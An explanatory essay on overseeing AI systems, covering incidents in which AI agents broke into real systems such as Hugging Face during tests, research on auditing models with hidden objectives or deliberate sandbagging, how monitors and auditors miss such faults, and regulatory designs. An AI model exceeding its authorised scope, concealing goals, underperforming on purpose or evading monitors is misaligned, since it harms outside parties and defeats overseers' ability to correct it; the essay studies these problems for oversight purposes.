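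The June alarm worked and staff correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue. The break-in began two weeks later. OpenAI reports that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. The company learned of the link to Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began. The delay on 19 July also mattered, because agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for security tools, before staff began to stop them.

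OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected this conduct. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions before they take effect would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its reasoning monitors had concentrated on employees' use of programming agents, so they did not cover these tests.

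The claim is plausible, since the agents often openly described their attempts to cheat. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its searches with hindsight, so it does not show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of attack. The product filters would also have flagged the test's authorised work as unsafe, and a filter that flags everything in a cybersecurity test cannot pick out when an agent leaves the test. The experiments also tested only detection, but on 27 June people received an alarm, investigated it and decided to carry on.

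Both companies' incidents suggest that being stuck on a task is a simpler warning sign. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model tried to abandon its task when it could not reach its target, and later tried to abandon it seven more times. Counting failed attempts and requests to stop could have drawn attention to both tests without anyone having to interpret the agents' intentions. The insurer's agent might be most likely to go beyond its task when a garage has ignored several emails, so the program could pass the claim to a person after the third unanswered email.

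OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even that could be too slow for some attacks, since Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour. The rule also works only if false alarms are rare. The insurer could pause its agent whenever the agent tried to log in to an outside computer, because that should almost never happen. But if it paused all payments for each of its 200 daily false alarms, it would make almost no payments.

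## What auditors can find

Anthropic and OpenAI did most of the investigating of their own incidents in 2026. An audit gives this work to an outsider. What an auditor can find depends on what she examines and how much access the company allows her.

### Four things to audit

An auditor could examine the insurer's documents and procedures, one of its models, the whole system in use, or the system's effects on customers:

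| What she examines | How | What she could find | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and procedures | Reads test reports and records of changes, and interviews staff | Nobody tested the new agent together with the fraud model | How often the agent misreads invoices, if the insurer never measured it |
| One model | Gives the agent invoices with known amounts | The agent sometimes reads €1,840 as €184.0 | Frauds that the system pays because the agent's clear descriptions lower the fraud scores |
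| The system in use | Sends test claims through the whole system and reads its logs | Those frauds, and a login to a garage's portal | Customers who gave up before they filed a claim |
| Effects | Compares payments and delays across groups of customers | Sick customers wait longest | Which part of the system causes the delay |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that some audits should examine how people respond to a system's output. At the insurer, such an audit might find that handlers approve almost any claim with a low fraud score.

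An audit of effects also needs an agreed criterion. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in every group. Both sides could use the same data to support their claims because they had tested different definitions of fairness.

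### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, she can also examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Auditors can also learn from staff, who may know about problems that nobody wrote down.

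The insurer could open its claims records and let an auditor interview its handlers. But if it rents the agent's language model from another company, it doesn't have the model's weights, so the auditor would also need that company's cooperation.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures. She can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

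An auditor who can only query a system can't study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked the model's answer. The difference matters if the company later sells the model without the filter. Auditors also benefit from the developer's records, which show where it took shortcuts and which tests it has already run.

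One of their examples is testing whether a model adjusts its answers to please liberal or conservative users. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect answers and look for a pattern. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activity can train a classifier to detect a user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers, but not proof, because the model may store the information in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

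*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum auditors need. Queries work on any kind of model, show how it behaves, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues that query access is not sufficient.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers object to deeper access mainly because information could leak. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and competitors could profit from details of how a company trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping some evidence private, and lists computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

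Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. A developer can run an auditor's analysis on its own servers and return only the results. The auditor could first develop her tests on a mock version of the model. Or she could work in a secure room at the developer's site, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. The developer can forbid her by contract to disclose what she learns, and Casper and colleagues suggest that employees who move to a competitor may pose a greater risk of leaks.

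They concede that the technical part of this is unfinished, because some results an auditor might request would let someone reconstruct the model's weights. Auditors can also limit who in their own organisation sees a secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename.

### A model with a concealed objective

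*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a fault whose nature only the researchers knew. Amodei cited this exercise in support of interpretability.

The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for exploiting some of these biases. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

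Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, examined features of the model's internal activity, and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find the objective.

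The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without the extra access, and it might have failed even with it. The experiment also could not separate the benefit of having the weights from the benefit of having the training data. In a follow-up, the researchers found a method that did not require the weights. The model had learned not to reveal its secret when writing as the assistant, but it could do so when they had it write the user's half of the conversation.

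### Automated auditors

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to AI agents. A single investigation found the concealed objective 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A different agent, which held many conversations with a model and looked for anything odd, found seven of ten faults that the researchers had planted through written instructions.

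*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 56 models that each conceal one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An auditing agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Some tools for examining internal activity worked well when tested alone but did not help the agent, which made poor use of their results. Access to a model's internal activity is therefore useful only if the auditor can interpret it.

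These benchmarks contain only faulty models, so they can measure how often an auditor finds a real fault but not how often she reports one in a sound model. In practice, she has to avoid these false alarms too. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and an auditor finds 80% of such faults but also reports a fault in 10% of sound models. About 70% of her reports would then be false.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to do badly on tests deliberately. Another team tried to pick these out from a group that also included honest models, but could not do so reliably. Retraining on a single correct example restored the deceptive models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove deception.

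An auditor who catches a model doing something bad still has to investigate why it happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have looked further into a model's worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. For example, a model that deletes a file may have misread its instructions.

### From planted faults to unplanned ones

Anthropic had every level of access to Claude Mythos 5, yet its audits before release did not reveal that the model would attack real systems during tests. Anthropic explains that it had never given the model a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At that rate, a handful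 of runs could reveal the fault, but the auditors had lacked this test, and access to the weights had not made up for it.

Outside auditors can miss such faults in the same way. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 before its release, using queries and a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 difficult software tasks, which tested how capable the model was but not whether it would attack a stranger's computer. The following month, in an exercise with a real internet connection, the British institute saw attacks on outsiders in nine of 43 runs.

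The cause of an unplanned fault can also be harder to find. Marks and colleagues had put documents about reward models into the training data, so the successful teams had a specific cause to find. When Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found examples in its training records but no single root cause. *AuditBench* gives another reason for caution, since planted behaviours were easier to find when models had learned them from documents describing the behaviour than from examples of it.

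Experiments with planted faults are still the best way to compare auditing methods, because the researchers know the right answer. But a 42% success rate on a planted objective does not mean auditors will find 42% of the faults in a model a company is about to release.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The main figure is

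impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. It does not set a minimum ratio. An auditor also cannot tell from the ratio whether the tool rejected good candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool.

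The city's own checks found little either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with people working under the law, found that the law's basic terms were so vague that auditors and their clients had to decide what counted as a covered tool or an independent auditor.

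### What METR has been able to see

METR has examined AI companies on very different terms. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in August 2026 studying the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which include the break-in but not the June alarm after which OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. The investigators could therefore learn much more about how the agents behaved than about how the company managed them.

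*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on Anthropic's report. For another project, METR had people inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms.

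| Subject | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Three people, six days on site | Redaction; METR noted any that mattered to its conclusions |
| Anthropic's account of misalignment risk | One internal report | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time people, about 15 interviews and internal data | Redaction; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

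The deepest access therefore led to the conclusion that readers are least able to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was able to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to describe what kind, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

METR also has a separate agreement to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Preparing for the investigation brought the fourth incident to light. METR's reports of 5 November are about the speed of research, not the break-ins.

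Document audits can produce critical findings too. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A review from March shows the limits of the method. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody at METR or Anthropic then knew that an early version of the same model had broken into real systems during a test in January. That incident was far from a catastrophe and happened before release, but an auditor who relies on the absence of known incidents needs to know how carefully anyone has looked for them.

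### Who pays and who can say no

Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluators and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but was not yet available.

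METR took no payment for its work on the speed of Anthropic's research, though it received free use of the company's models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify such employees. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

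METR's criticism of the February report is evidence that METR will publish findings its host dislikes. But the criticism did not force Anthropic to delay a product, so it doesn't show what would happen if a finding did. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Without a veto, Anthropic has one less way to put pressure on the evaluators, but it still decides whether they may stay.

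### How soon an audit goes out of date

An audit of a model applies only to the version the auditor examined. Under a rule that requires yearly audits, like New York's, a company that replaces its model every three months could use four versions in a year and have only one audited. Large changes to a hiring tool might justify an earlier audit, but someone would have to decide which changes count as large.

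A careful audit can be out of date by the time it is published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, in which case the outside confirmation came 16 weeks late.

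Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep checking systems after release, using statistics to estimate the risk that a system has broken a stated requirement. Evaluators who work inside a company can also see new versions as they appear. But the longer they stay, the more they depend on the company's goodwill, and the more likely they are to become friends with the people whose work they judge.

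The insurer would not have to repeat every part of an audit after each update. An auditor could run the same few thousand invoices through the new agent and the rest of the system within a day, provided the developers had not used those invoices to improve it. Her review of the release procedure would stay useful as long as staff followed it. An audit of which customers wait longest would need months of claims, and by the time she had collected them, the insurer might have replaced the agent.

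## What regulators can know and require

An auditor can report that a system is unsafe, but usually only a regulator can make a company change or withdraw it. A regulator can do this while knowing much less about the system than its developers do. To repair the fault, the insurer's engineers have to find out why clearer descriptions of damage lowered the fraud scores. An insurance regulator mainly needs to know how often the company settles claims wrongly, how soon it notices, and whether someone can stop the payments and compensate customers.

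Regulators of the most capable AI models have a harder job because some of the harms they worry about have never happened. They have no past cases of these harms to count, so they need evidence about what a model could do and whether its developer could contain it.

### Information, expertise and speed

Companies hold most of this evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained to the US Senate in September that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. Legal powers reduce this problem but don't solve it, because a regulator can't ask about an incident it hasn't heard of. Since August 2026 the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has been able to restrict or recall a model. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the European Commission has sent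 its first formal requests for information, which cover security, outside testing and monitoring after release. But the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an accident in May, when its models escaped a test.

Regulators also need people who can interpret what companies send them. In 2025 the EU AI Office reported more than 125 staff, some of whom work on promoting AI, and offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with testing models. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2026 to expand the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All three agencies may have grown since. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $200 million a year in their evaluation partnership, more than twice the British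 institute's budget.

Neither the British institute nor CAISI can demand a model from a developer. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Eleven jurisdictions now have an institute of this kind, so the institutes could share some of the work.

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and its main duties for high-risk uses will apply only from December 2027. A company that replaces its model every three months would go through 26 versions between the proposal and that date. In the United States, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Amodei, in *Policy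 on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as slow.

Governments can move faster without new laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. However, such a deadline does not increase the number of qualified auditors.

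### Four designs

Regulators can choose among several kinds of rule, each of which works only if people can know certain things:

| Design | What the company must do | What people must be able to know |
|---|---|---|
| Required processes | Follow set steps, such as keeping logs and assessing risks | Which steps reduce harm |
| Required performance | Achieve a stated result by any method | How to measure the result |
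| Approval before release | Wait until the regulator agrees | Whether evidence from before release predicts behaviour in use |
| Observation and quick intervention | Report problems and obey orders to fix them | That harm has begun, soon enough to stop it |

The EU AI Act mostly requires processes for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants. These systems must automatically record events, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. Its maker must collect data on its performance after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

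EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI in July 2026. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling car claims, so the invented insurer would probably have none of these duties even then.

Inspectors can easily check that logs exist, but a company could keep perfect logs of a system that underpays its customers. British rules on model risk, which do not cover insurers, require more than logs. Since May 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need have had to list all their important models, rank them by risk, and have people who did not build them challenge their assumptions. They must also compare the models' predictions with what happens, and hold bought-in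 models to the same standard.

The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes the Bank's existing rules as flexible and focused on outcomes. But in a speech in June, summarised in MLex's *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI* (2026), its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, urged regulators to consider whether such rules are enough.

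A performance rule leaves the method to the company. Limits on car emissions work this way, but they depend heavily on the test, which Volkswagen cheated by programming diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only while being tested. Suppose a regulator required insurers' agents to misread fewer than one invoice in 1,000. Checking 3,000 invoices for each version of an agent would take about 250 hours, so testing 100 insurers that each release four versions a year would take 100,000 hours a year, or about 60 full-time staff. The regulator would probably make insurers do the tests and repeat a random sample of them itself.

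Many medical devices normally need approval before release. In the United States, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans generally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks makers to describe each planned change, how they will test it and what risks it brings. Once the plan is approved, they can make those changes without applying again.

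This partly solves the problem of evidence going out of date when a model changes. The insurer could write a similar plan for retraining its agent that requires testing the agent and the fraud model together. But makers can plan only for changes they can foresee, and nobody could list in advance the new abilities of a much more capable model or the tests that would find them.

Congress is considering several of these designs. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None was law as of 4 December 2026:

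- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act** relies mainly on processes. As introduced in July, it required risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which are published descriptions of a model and its tests, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
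- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

With observation and quick intervention, a regulator accepts that some harm will happen first. If the harm accumulates steadily,

harm before it stops = harm per day × (days to notice + days to act)

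An insurer that underpays ten customers a day for 30 days can repay all 300 people. But Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, so even a regulator that acted within a day of the discovery would have been about seven months late.

The AI Office has strong powers of this kind, but they may not cover the incidents of 2026. The AI Act is largely product law, built around placing something on the market, but the models broke into real systems during tests. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties begin when they start the main training run. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told her that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before release. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a company can also sidestep an order by saying that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He suggested that regulators might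 require restrictions on internet access until the company fixes the problem.

### When the responsible company lacks the evidence

A company that has to explain an AI system's decision often doesn't have the records to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, explains that such a decision usually comes from a chain of models, data, software and people, often controlled by different organisations. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that applied.

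The insurer rents its agent's language model from another company. Suppose a customer files a €1,840 claim in March for a damaged car. The agent's description of the damage contributes to a fraud score of 0.72, and the claim waits six weeks for a handler. The customer complains in September. By then the supplier has replaced the model, and the insurer has rewritten the agent's instructions. If the insurer kept only records of the claim and the payment, it can confirm the delay but not find out what caused it.

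A better record would include the documents the agent read, its instructions, the description it wrote, the versions of both models, the score, the threshold and the name of the handler. At 100 kilobytes per claim, one gigabyte a day would be cheap to store, although the insurer would have to protect the personal data in it. With this record, the insurer could tell the customer that her score exceeded 0.7. It could also rerun the old fraud model on the stored description, changing one phrase at a time to see which phrases had raised the score.

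The insurer could not fully reconstruct why the agent chose those phrases. The supplier may have retired that version of the language model, and even the same version might write something different on a second run. Most complaints could be resolved without this explanation, because the customer needs to know what delayed her claim and whether the delay was justified. But the explanation would matter if the agent made claims sound suspicious more often for one group of customers than for others. The insurer could detect this by comparing many stored descriptions, but might need the supplier's help to find the cause.

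The insurer should therefore settle terms before it signs the contract, such as notice before a model changes, access to old versions for a fixed period and prompt reports of faults. A small insurer may have little power to get these terms from a large AI company. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to businesses that build on those models, but that documentation does not include records of individual customers' claims.

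Regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. Britain has a regime for doing this with companies on which much of the financial system depends. A committee of MPs criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). If these companies were included, regulators could use one inspection of a supplier to answer questions that hundreds of banks and insurers would otherwise have to ask separately.

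AI agents make responsibility less clear. *Growth and regulation*, a July speech by the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), explains that a person who appoints an agent is typically responsible while the agent stays within its instructions, and that an agent who exceeds them becomes responsible. This works for human agents and companies because they can be sued. An AI agent can't be, so if the insurer's agent logs in to a garage's portal without permission, the insurer is the only party in that relationship who could be held liable. If the law made the insurer liable for everything its agent did, the insurer would have a good reason to restrict the agent's access, even if this made it less useful.

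### Test first, wait for evidence, or slow down

Bailey returned to the subject in September 2026, warning that models which help to improve themselves could reduce society's ability to intervene. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes his view that "a sensible starting point is rigorous model testing", both before and after deployment. He thought that formal regulation might emerge over time but was not the place to start. According to *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026), he would start with testing because it helps people understand complex systems, find weaknesses and decide whether safeguards deserve confidence.

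This order makes sense if nobody yet knows which rules would work, but it requires that someone can obtain the models. Lyon's newspaper, City AM, has also reported that the White House told AI companies to withhold models from the British institute. Bailey had called in July for governments to coordinate testing internationally. If access is voluntary, that coordination depends on the goodwill of other governments as well as companies. This is why ARI and its allies want binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

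*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious, argues against early rules. The engineer accepts codes, standards and even criminal penalties where there is a credible technical basis for expecting a failure, but objects to rules based on conjecture. Such rules may restrict the experiments that would reveal the real risks, and so preserve the uncertainty that justified them. Designers may also build a rule's assumptions into technical infrastructure that outlasts the rule, and restrictions can protect established companies from new competitors.

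As an alternative, the engineer proposes an observatory with access to data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can act quickly. Reports of near misses allow action before anyone is hurt. But most of this depends on law, because companies are unlikely to volunteer all their near misses, and an authority cannot restrict a system unless legislators have given it the power. The engineer is therefore objecting more to detailed rules about imagined harms than to regulation in general. The proposal also relies on companies noticing their own incidents, which they were slow to do in 2026.

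Testing and observation both require good measurements. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Osborne worries that our ability to build AI systems is outpacing our ability to measure them, and that people base important decisions on single test scores with no estimate of uncertainty. She wants every safety claim to state its assumptions and when it expires. For example, the insurer might claim with 95% confidence that its agent misreads fewer than one invoice in 1,000, as long as at most 5% of invoices are foreign and the supplier has not changed the model. A regulator could check both conditions.

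Britain's national measurement laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, and *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) reports that it asked for evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first. This work is needed because many benchmarks rest on unclear definitions or weak methods, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* found, yet the AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules on assessing risk.

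Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. She worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety claims before companies make any claims precise enough to check. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the measurements come from the same environment as the models being measured. It proposes governing through continuing inquiry, but inquiry also needs measurements, preferably ones that the companies did not design.

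In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), whose company builds some of the most capable models, argues for slowing AI development. He is concerned that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He proposes evaluators inside each company, modelled partly on bank supervisors, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global coordination.

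The engineer distrusts conjectures like the prediction about the internet, though this one extrapolates from an attack that did happen. Amodei also answers the worry about lost experiments. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show the relevant faults, but that present models do show them, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called halting development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

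A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company may therefore do best by continuing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer a slower race. Binding limits could solve this, but critics doubt that the companies should design them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) judges that a draft law Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made dangerous models harder to block than they are under present law.

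Regulators also need to be able to measure the pace of development to enforce a limit on it. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If a law had capped the pace at 1.5 times the earlier one, even evaluators with deep access could not have established whether Anthropic was complying. Regulators could more easily enforce a rule that a company must pause after a serious incident until outsiders have checked its safeguards, because they would only have to establish that the incident happened and that the check took place.

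The case for waiting is strongest where regulators can see harm early and companies can correct it, as with underpaid insurance claims. It is weaker for attacks that spread within hours or go unnoticed for months. Since legislation takes years, legislators who want regulators to be able to stop a model involved in such attacks have to create that power before they have proof that it will be needed. They can let a regulator decide which tests developers must run and how fast they may work, and revise those rules as measurements improve.
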